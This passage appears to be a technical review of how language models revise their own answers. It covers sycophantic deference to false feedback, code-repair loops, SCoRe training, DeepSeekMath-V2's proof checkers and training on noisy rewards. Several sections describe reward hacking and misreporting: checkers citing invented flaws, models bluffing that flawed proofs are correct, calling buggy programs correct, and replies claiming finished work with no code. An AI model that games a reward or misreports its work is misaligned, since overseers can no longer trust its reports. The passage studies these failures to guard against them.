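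Part of the reason seems to be that a model with no complaint to address makes more changes to tone and layout, which a judge tends to reward. Errors that a model can't find while revising are also harder for it to notice while judging. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error unaided, but 72.2% of the time if it had needed feedback.

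A team that compares revisions by general preference could discard real repairs, and training on user ratings has a related risk. It is safer to show the judge the complaint, ask whether the revision resolves it, and check separately for new errors.

### When the feedback is false

A user who says an answer is wrong may be mistaken, and so may a checker. *MulFeRL* (2026), which trains models to revise with written feedback, found that false verdicts consistently made revisions worse. Completely corrupted diagnostics also did harm.

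The damage from wrong feedback depends on how readily the model changes its answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on questions about facts and maths. After each correct answer, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 73.6% of its correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B 70.5%, Gemma 3 4B 49.9%, and Qwen3-8B 17.1%.

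Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. A model that abandons 70% of these wrongly rejected answers would have a corruption rate of 7%, while one that abandons 17% would have a rate of 1.7%. Real rates will depend on the wording of the feedback, but a checker that is safe with one model can do considerable harm with another.

A false claim lowers a model's performance more when it comes with reasons. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) presented misleading suggestions in three ways. A plausible wrong solution from another model cut performance by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best models without the suggestions but became highly vulnerable to such solutions. This is a risk for loops that use judge models, because a judge that wrongly rejects an answer can usually produce a fluent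 explanation of the supposed error. Earlier findings summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also suggest that naming an alternative answer usually sways a model more than expressing doubt, and that repeated objections overturn more answers.

Researchers call this kind of deference *sycophancy*, but not every change of mind after an objection is a failure. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told models that their answers didn't seem right, without giving a reason, and varied the length of the reply they could write before answering again. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test:

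| Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

When the model had room to work through the question again, it abandoned somewhat more right answers but corrected far more wrong ones. The same objection could still lower accuracy in other settings. OLMo-2 7B lost 1.2 points on a science test where it started just above its break-even accuracy, although a loss that small could be chance.

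A test of how a model handles objections should therefore count both kinds of change. SycEval, a 2025 test described in *FIGS* (2026), challenges answers with increasing force, from plain contradiction to an invented citation. It reports the two kinds separately but includes both in its overall sycophancy rate, so a model that corrects its mistakes can look more sycophantic. A control conversation also helps. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tests eleven frontier models with nine wordings and pairs each challenge with a conversation that differs only in the user's line. Comparing the two separates the effect of the challenge from changes that would have happened anyway.

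The simplest defence is to instruct the model not to change its answer merely because the user objects. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes a prompt with this instruction and another to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. In Lee's experiment, an instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B, which abandoned 7.3% of its right answers with the instruction and 7.9% without it. That test used 96-token replies, which leave little room to look for a reason, so the instruction may work better with longer replies.

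Stronger interventions can also make a model keep its wrong answers. Lee shifted Qwen3-4B's internal activations in the direction associated with keeping an answer, then read its new answer without letting it reason first. The model stopped abandoning right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task. It gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its errors about 50 points less often when shown real evidence. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Qwen3-8B seldom gave in to begin with, and training it against pressure made it give in more often on all four sets of questions.

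Asking for evidence is more promising if the software enforces the request. When a user disputes an answer, the software can run a test or retrieve a relevant document, and keep the old answer unless the result contradicts it. It should open any source the user cites, since the citation may be invented. The evidence should also be labelled as a reference, because Ma and colleagues found that models corrected 54–64% of their errors when they were given a relevant passage as a reference note, but only 40–56% when the same passage appeared as the user's opinion. If the software finds no evidence, the model can keep its answer and list what evidence would change it.

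### Keeping the best version of a program

In code repair, the software can test every version, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to keep a correct answer. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) had Qwen2.5-7B revise faulty solutions to 30 short Python tasks. The model always had to make three revisions, even if the first succeeded, and hidden tests later showed which versions were correct.

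When the prompt included detailed, up-to-date test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. But 85.3% of the runs produced a correct program at some point, so in 16% of all runs the model wrote a correct program and then broke it. When the test results showed only "pass" or "fail", fewer runs produced a correct program (80%), but the model broke it in only 8% of all runs, so slightly more runs ended with a correct program (72.0%). The detailed feedback was therefore better only if the loop saved correct programs when the model produced them.

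Some losses happen because the prompt contains an outdated test report. Gao and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5-14B correct programs and varying the accompanying text. The model broke 34 of 135 programs when the text was a failure report from an earlier, faulty version, and 4 when the report was current. It broke 17 when the text was irrelevant but of the same length, so the outdated content probably accounts for only part of the harm.

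One of their tasks used a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Suppose a user wants a shift of four places that also works for capitals. The tests expect `hi` to become `lm`, `cat` to become `gex`, `xyz` to become `bcd`, and `Hi` to become `Lm`. A repair loop might go like this:

| Version | Shift | Handles capitals | Tests passed | Action by the software |
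|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | No | 0 of 4 | Save A with its test report |
| B | 4 | No | 3 of 4 | Replace A with B and B's report |
| C | 12 | Yes | 0 of 4 | Discard C and return to B |
| D | 4 | Yes | 4 of 4 | Save D and stop |

Version C is a regression. The model added support for capitals, but it also changed the shift, because A's report was still in the prompt and the model treated the failures in it as faults in B. In the real experiment, an outdated report likewise led Qwen2.5-7B to change a correct shift of 4 back to 12 in all five runs. A loop without a saved version would have continued from C, or returned C to the user if the limit had been three versions. Here the software returns to B and sends the model only B's report, which shows one failure, on `Hi`.

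The main part of such a loop is short:

```python
def repair(program, limit):
    best, report = program, run_tests(program)
    for _ in range(limit):
        if not report.failed:
            break
        candidate = revise(best, report)
        if candidate is None:
            continue
        new_report = run_tests(candidate)
        if new_report.failed < report.failed:
            best, report = candidate, new_report
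    return best, report
```

Here `report.failed` is the set of failed tests, and `<` between two sets in Python means that the second contains everything in the first and at least one more item. A new version therefore replaces the saved one only if it fixes at least one test and breaks none. The code replaces the program and its report together, so they always match. In a larger system, where tests run in the background, each report should include a *hash* of the code it describes, which is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. The software can then reject a report whose hash doesn't match the current program.

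The `None` case covers replies that contain no readable program. In the experiment with correct programs and current reports, all five of Qwen2.5-7B's losses came from replies that said the work was done and included no code. The software counted those replies as broken programs, but it should have kept the existing program.

The strict acceptance rule rejects a revision that fixes three tests but breaks one, even though that revision might be a useful step towards a full repair. A loop could instead keep revising from there, with the saved version as a fallback.

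Gao and colleagues estimated that matching reports to versions would have stopped 12 of the 7B model's 19 recorded regressions and 34 of the 14B model's 69. They estimated that checking every new version against a further set of tests before accepting it would have stopped all 19 of the 7B model's regressions and 67 of the 14B model's. If a team can add only one safeguard, the check on new versions is the better choice.

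In a live comparison, the safeguards protected correct programs but reduced the number of repairs. An ordinary loop broke 13 of 135 correct programs, while a loop with both safeguards broke none. Starting from faulty programs, the ordinary loop repaired 100 of 135 and the loop with safeguards repaired 93. All 13 broken programs came from three tasks, so they are weaker evidence of a benefit than 13 failures spread across many tasks would be.

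### When to stop

The loop above stops when every test passes. A looser rule lets the model decide when it has finished. Gao and colleagues applied several rules to the same 900 recorded runs:

| Stop when | Runs that end in acceptance | Accepted programs that are wrong | Runs that end with a correct program accepted | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares the work finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% | 1.03 |
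| It does so and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% | 1.55 |
| It does so and a separate set of tests passes | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% | 1.56 |
| A judge model accepts, the separate tests pass and the evidence is current | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 2.27 |

Running the visible tests removed most of the wrong acceptances and also raised the number of correct programs, because the loop kept working on programs that the model would have submitted too early. Neither the separate tests nor the strictest rule accepted any wrong programs, but the strictest rule rejected half of the correct programs that the simpler test-based rules delivered. The separate tests could still accept wrong programs, since zero wrong acceptances in 30 tasks is compatible with a true error rate of up to 9.5%. They also came from the same benchmark as the hidden tests used for scoring.

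A loop also needs a rule for programs that never pass their tests. Most of the gains in *Feedback Friction* came within four rounds, so stopping after two consecutive revisions that fix nothing is a reasonable default, which the team can adjust using its own records. A fresh attempt, without the failed versions in the prompt, is probably a better use of any remaining compute. If that fails too, the software can return the best version with a list of the tests it still fails, so the user doesn't mistake it for a finished program.

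If the tests check everything that matters, saving the best version removes the risk that another round will ruin a good program. The break-even condition then matters less, and the decision to continue depends mainly on the resources another round would use. With incomplete tests, every extra revision is another chance for a wrong program to pass. For example, when Gao and colleagues tried their safeguards on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects, the loop using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B accepted nine repairs, six of which were wrong.

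## Training a model to find and fix its own errors

Prompting a model to criticise its own answer relies on its existing behaviour, which training can change. The obvious approach is to train the model to reproduce transcripts in which a good correction follows a wrong answer. This can work with enough data, but Kamoi and colleagues found that many such methods used more than 100,000 examples, often with feedback from people or a stronger model. Collecting these is expensive, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to provide feedback, so it would be better if a model could learn from its own attempts.

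### Why imitation falls short

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own solutions on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model solved each problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and wrote a second solution. They made training examples from the model's own solutions in two ways. STaR keeps only the transcripts in which the model turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT builds artificial transcripts by placing a right solution after a wrong one. Each method also had a version with extra examples in which both solutions were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

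The table shows the results on 500 test problems. The paper reports changed answers as shares of all problems, so the rates are recalculated here: the correction rate c is a share of the wrong first answers, and the corruption rate γ is a share of the right first answers.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
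| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

A model trained only on successful repairs kept changing right answers to wrong ones. The extra examples prevented most of that damage, but they also prevented repairs. In the last row, revision didn't change whether any answer was correct.

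One cause is that the errors in the transcripts come from the model as it was before training, and its mistakes change as it learns. Throughout training, Kumar and colleagues had the Pair-SFT model correct both a fixed set of first answers from the original model and fresh first answers of its own. It got better at correcting the fixed set and worse at correcting its own. The same happened with code. Pair-SFT raised a model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

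The other cause is that a model can imitate most of a correction transcript by copying the first answer. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, whereas the fine-tuned models often returned theirs unchanged.

Reinforcement learning deals with the first cause, because the model trains on attempts it has just made, but it doesn't automatically deal with the second. A model can earn a reward for a right second answer by learning to repair mistakes, or by answering correctly the first time and repeating itself. Both strategies can score equally well on the training problems. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't widen, and the model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt.

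### SCoRe: two stages and a bonus for improvement

SCoRe discourages a model from repeating its first answer as its second. In the first stage of training, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model. Since the first answers can't improve much, the model has to raise its reward by writing better second ones.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement between them. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

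α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, for example, the rewards are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

With the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one earns the lowest reward. But changing a wrong answer to a right one earns more than being right both times, so a model could in principle increase its reward by learning to get the first answer wrong. This did not appear to happen on MATH, where the first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

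The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval.

| | First answer right | Second answer right | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

The paper's headline result on MATH is that training improved self-correction by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Nearly all of the improvement (14.4 points) came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The original model was also an easy baseline to beat because its prompt suggested that the answer contained an error. With Self-Refine's prompts, the original model lost only one point. The programming result is better evidence that a model can learn to fix its own errors, since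 7.3 of the 9.2 points gained came from correcting more wrong answers.

The gain between attempts on MATH fell by roughly half, to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. These differences amount to about ten problems out of 500, so they only roughly indicate how much each part contributes. SCoRe's revisions also helped when the total number of solutions was held fixed, a comparison that many earlier studies left out. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for first attempts and half for revisions raised it by 10.5.

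SCoRe needs outside feedback during training, when an answer key or a test suite determines every reward, but not when the model answers a user. Kumar and colleagues trained the model to revise its answer only once, so the results don't show whether a second revision would help.

### What followed SCoRe

SCoRe always has the model answer a second time, even when the first answer is right. *PAG* (2025) trains the model to judge its first answer and revise only if it finds the answer wrong. This is meant to keep the model from drifting into superficial revisions, and it removes the need for a separate first stage. Singh and colleagues train a single model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions, so that its judgement adapts as its mistakes change. They report gains of 7–9% over standard reinforcement learning when the model chooses among several of its solutions. On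 programming, its single answers also improved by up to 8.7%.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to correct errors partway through a solution. Given correct steps followed by one wrong step, the model is trained to prefer a continuation that repairs the wrong step over one that builds on it.

Models that use tools can also learn to recover from errors without a bonus for doing so. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) collected 191 transcripts containing a failed tool call, about half from a model trained with reinforcement learning and half from the same model before that training. Both models continued from every transcript. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the original.

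Training on reflective text can improve a model without teaching it to correct itself. *First Try Matters* fine-tuned two small models on reasoning transcripts cut off after one to six candidate answers, with the same total amount of text for each cutoff. Final accuracy was about four points higher with the longest transcripts than with the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later changes for only 0.3. All the transcripts ended in right answers and most of the reflection in them confirmed an answer, so the models saw few examples of a wrong answer being corrected. A rise in final accuracy after such training is therefore weak evidence of self-correction unless the experimenter scores the first answer separately.

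### DeepSeekMath-V2: a checker for written proofs

SCoRe checks final answers against an answer key, but a proof in ordinary language has no final answer to check. Even when a problem has a numerical answer, a model can reach it through faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, set out to train a model that checks proofs without a reference solution, then use that model to train one that writes proofs.

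Researchers at DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had one of the company's earlier models write and refine proofs. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0.

The checker reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and predicts the expert's score. Its reward in training was

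1 − |predicted score − expert score|

as long as it kept to the required format. If the expert gave 0, for example, a prediction of 0 earned 1, a prediction of 0.5 earned 0.5, and a prediction of 1 earned nothing.

This reward has a loophole because it depends only on the score, not the critique. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A checker that gives the proof 0 but attributes the failure to a valid inequality still earns the full reward. That critique doesn't help a model repair the proof, and may lead it to rewrite the part that was right.

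Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second checker, called a meta-verifier, which assesses whether the flaws in a critique exist and whether they justify the first checker's score. Experts scored a set of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the second checker learned by the same method to predict those scores. The first checker's original reward was then multiplied by the second checker's score, so a correct prediction supported only by invented flaws received no reward.

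The average quality of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. Both quality figures came from the second checker, and the first checker was trained to get high scores from it, so some of the rise may reflect the second checker's biases.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers separate evidence that rewarding the critique helps. A proof checker trained with a reward for its verdict alone rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs. When the reward also depended on its reasons, it rejected 72.1% and accepted slightly more valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is only a few proofs.

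Kong and colleagues compare each critique with an expert's analysis of the same proof, so a checker loses some of its reward for missing a flaw. DeepSeek's second checker, however, has no such analysis and is instructed to treat a critique that finds no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious ones. It therefore catches invented flaws but not missed ones, so a checker can be penalised for missing a flaw only through the experts' score.

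### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The first checker's score could now serve as the reward for a model that writes proofs. But Shao and colleagues noticed that when this model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the checker easily found flaws. They therefore made it write a self-assessment in the same format as the checker's critiques, and rewarded both parts:

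reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The first checker gives the proof score. The assessment score is the product of two numbers. The first measures how close the model's own score is to the first checker's, and the second is the second checker's rating of how well founded the assessment is. In the table, this rating is assumed to be 1 when the model's score is accurate, and also when the model reports no flaws, because the second checker's rules require it to accept such assessments.

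| Checker's score for the proof | Model's own score | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

A correct proof, accurately described, earns a reward of 1.0. A failed proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the failure and nothing if it claims success. Repairing the proof before submitting it raises the reward by 0.76 over admitting the failure, so the best strategy is to find flaws and fix them.

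Whether admitting failure pays also depends on the checker. Suppose the checker will give a proof either 1 or 0, and q is the probability that it gives 1. If the model claims success, its expected reward is q. If it gives itself 0, the expected reward is 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q)m, where m is the average score for the flaws it describes. Claiming success is better when

q > m / (1 + m)

If the model can always name a real flaw, m is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If its descriptions score only 0.5 on average, the threshold drops to 33%, so a model that suspects an error but can't find it has a stronger incentive to bluff. The weight of 0.24 cancels out of the comparison, so it affects how strongly training favours honesty but not which choice scores higher on average.

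For an invalid proof, q is the chance that the checker accepts it. Kong and colleagues tested models on 888 proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid ones. With a checker like that, bluffing on invalid proofs would earn more reward than a perfect admission. GPT-5.5 accepted 27%, a rate at which honesty would earn more reward than bluffing as long as the model being trained could usually name the flaw.

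*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a similar incentive on models that judged whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward b without any check, while answering "buggy" earned r if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. If a fraction p of the inputs it supplies work, answering "buggy" earns pr on average. Runs that started with pr below b ended with the model calling nearly every buggy program correct, unless it quickly got better at finding failing inputs. No run that started with pr above b ended this way.

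Rewarding models too heavily for admitting errors caused a different problem. When pr was three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. DeepSeek's reward guards against this by giving the 0.24 for agreement with the checker, so a model loses it by calling a correct proof flawed.

### Replacing the human scores

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder to find, and the checker needed new examples to keep up. At first experts scored new proofs with the help of several critiques from the checker. Shao and colleagues then automated the scoring:

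1. The first checker writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the second checker gives m opinions. The critique counts as valid if most of them confirm the flaw.
3. If at least k valid critiques give the proof the lowest score that any critique gave it, that becomes its label.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the software discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

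In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human scoring. It works because finding a flaw is harder than confirming one that has been pointed out. If each critique independently has a 10% chance of finding a subtle error, at least one of 32 critiques will find it about 97% of the time. The labels can therefore be better than the checker's usual judgement, and training on them teaches the checker to find errors in one reading that used to take many. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement.

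### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the finished model used its own critiques to search for proofs. It began with 64 proofs of a problem and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then took the 64 best-scoring proofs, paired each with eight critiques, preferably ones that reported flaws, and wrote a revision for each pair. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 critiques or it had completed 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

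| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, gold-medal level |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems and part of another, gold-medal level |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

Experts also graded the model on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems. The Decoder's *Deepseekmath V2 is Deepseeks latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports that the model scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half, where Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7%.

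The expert grades matter because other results in the paper come from DeepSeek's own checker. The checker rated the model's single attempts at 91 problems above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its scores for proofs rose over up to seven rounds of revision. A model trained to score well with that checker has an advantage in both tests. In the competitions, mathematicians also accepted the proofs that passed all 64 checks, and on problems the model hadn't fully solved, it usually identified the real gaps.

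DeepSeek soon used the same techniques in a general model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that its Speciale version scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, also at gold-medal level. The paper also reports that in tasks with many tool calls, the standard V3.2 model often checked its work redundantly until the transcript exceeded the model's 128,000-token limit.

### How much of the feedback comes from the model

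The standard DeepSeekMath-V2 learned came from people, even though the model wrote the proofs, criticised them and eventually labelled its own training data.

| Stage | Who judged |
|---|---|
| Training the first checker | Experts scored proofs |
| Training the second checker | Experts scored critiques |
| Labelling new proofs in earlier rounds | Experts, helped by the checker's critiques |
| Labelling new proofs in the last two rounds | Both checkers, with quality checks against experts |
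| Rewarding the proof-writing model | Both checkers |
| Searching for competition proofs | The proof-writing model itself |
| Grading the competition proofs | Experts |

The model generates its own feedback when it answers, but its training used an external signal, as SCoRe's did. Both systems differ in this way from methods whose rewards never used one.

The anchor was weakest in the last two rounds, when an error that both checkers miss could have entered the labels. Suppose neither checker recognises a certain misuse of a theorem. All n critiques miss it, so the second checker has nothing to review, and no disagreement arises that would send the proof to an expert. The proof then gets a label of 1. Training on that label makes the first checker more confident in the error, and the proof-writing model gets a full reward for repeating it.

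The proof-writing model and the checker could plausibly share a blind spot because they are closely related. In each round, the proof-writing model started from the trained checker's parameters, and the next round's checker started from a model that combined both skills. The final search used one model for everything.

Extra checks by the same model don't reliably expose such errors. Kong and colleagues' best checker accepted 23% of invalid proofs in a single pass, and 15% survived eight passes. Practically none would have survived if the checker's errors were independent from pass to pass. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) likewise found that three ordinary checking methods repeatedly accepted the same invalid proofs. A stricter method that examined each step found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of eleven valid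 ones.

Being good at writing proofs doesn't remove the problem either. In Kong and colleagues' tests, structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, caused only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures when it wrote proofs, but it missed 25 invalid proofs with such errors when it was the checker. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), from Nvidia and academic researchers, suggests that checkers often reward a proof's style or procedure instead of its validity. A proof-writing model could easily learn to produce the style these checkers reward.

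The expert grades are good evidence that no such blind spot ruined DeepSeekMath-V2's work on contest problems. But they cover only a few proofs from familiar kinds of contest, so they are weaker evidence about research mathematics, where proofs may contain kinds of errors the experts never scored. A team that copies the automatic labelling should have experts read both the disputed proofs and a random sample of those that passed every check. Using a checker from another developer, or a formal proof where feasible, would also give some protection.

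## Training on rewards with random errors

A checker with a blind spot makes the same mistake every time. Other checker errors are closer to random, such as a test that sometimes times out on a good program, or a judge model that gives the same answer different verdicts on different days. Training can work despite a surprising number of these errors because of how it turns verdicts into updates.

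### Comparing answers within a group

The usual training method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, here 1 or 0.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
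4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to their size.

Training can also include *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change the probability of each token, and a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from departing from its behaviour before training.

Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. A single mistake by the checker changes every advantage in the group:

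| Checker's verdicts | Accepted answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 2 right: +1.73 each | 6 wrong: −0.58 each |
| One false positive | 2 right and 1 wrong: +1.29 each | 5 wrong: −0.77 each |
| One false negative | 1 right: +2.65 | 1 right and 6 wrong: −0.38 each |

With the false positive, training reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as each of the two right ones, and the right answers' advantage falls by about a quarter. The update still helps on balance, because the six wrong answers have an average advantage of −0.43, compared with +1.29 for the right ones. If all eight answers were wrong, the model would learn nothing from correct verdicts, and one false positive would only reinforce a wrong answer, with an advantage of +2.65.

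### Why random errors scale the signal by J

Over many groups, what matters is the average advantage of right and wrong answers. Let p be the model's accuracy on a question. If errors are random, a right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong answer earns FPR, so the average reward is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR. Subtracting this average leaves:

- for a right answer, (1 − p)(TPR − FPR) = (1 − p)J
- for a wrong answer, −p(TPR − FPR) = −pJ

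An error-free checker would give 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the average signal by J, which doesn't change its direction as long as J is positive. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the average signal is 70% as large as it would be without errors. The false positives fall on different wrong answers each time, so no particular mistake is consistently rewarded.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor, because errors also change how much the rewards vary. The average advantages of right and wrong answers then differ by J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For this checker and a model that is right 25% of the time, the difference is 1.45, or 63% of the 2.31 that correct verdicts would give. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the scaling is exactly J in Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the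 division.

### Learning above, at and below zero

Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the test suite's verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
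|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The model learned when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. At a J of 0.3, false positives harmed learning more than false negatives, probably because advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. A weak model seldom earns a reward when the checker makes only false negatives, and this division gives rare rewards large advantages. At 12.8% accuracy, the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. In groups of eight, the gaps are closer, about 0.75 and 0.60, because many groups contain no reward.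 False negatives might become the more harmful error late in training, since the theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that the last errors disappear faster when the checker never rejects a right answer.

The same theory predicts that with a positive J, noisy training eventually reaches the accuracy of clean training but takes longer. The experiment ended too early to confirm this, with every noisy run still behind clean training. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the original model. Noise weakens the push, so it lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts.

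### Four ways to flip a test result

Plesner and colleagues tested whether the pattern of errors matters as well as their rate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks, with three tests per task and 16 programs per group, and flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The scores are essentially the share of tests passed on 90 other tasks, checked without errors.

| What flips together | Runs | Best score | Score at the last common step |
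|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 4 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Each result separately | 2 | 85.4 | 85.2 |
| All results for one program | 2 | 86.4 | 86.3 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 2 | 89.3 | 88.1 |
| All results for all 16 programs | 6 | 89.1 | 88.3 |

Errors shared by the whole group did little harm. Flipping every result in a group reverses every advantage, but the nine correct groups out of ten outweigh the reversed one. Errors in single programs lowered the best score by three to five points, even though the average reward was the same in all four cases. Much of the difference probably comes from groups in which every program is correct, which become common as the model improves and normally produce no update. Flipping the whole group keeps the rewards equal, so there is still no update, but flipping one result gives that correct program an advantage of almost −4.

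The next table shows how scores changed as whole-group flips became more frequent. It averages each run's scores at the same two late steps. Clean training scored 89.0.

| Groups flipped | J | Score | Difference from clean training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
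| 50% | 0 | 35.5 | −53.5 (too variable to estimate) |

With up to 20% noise, the observed loss was at most one point, but the intervals include losses of three or four points. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 tasks, so new tasks would add uncertainty. This is also the mildest kind of noise, because the software drew new errors each time a task came up.

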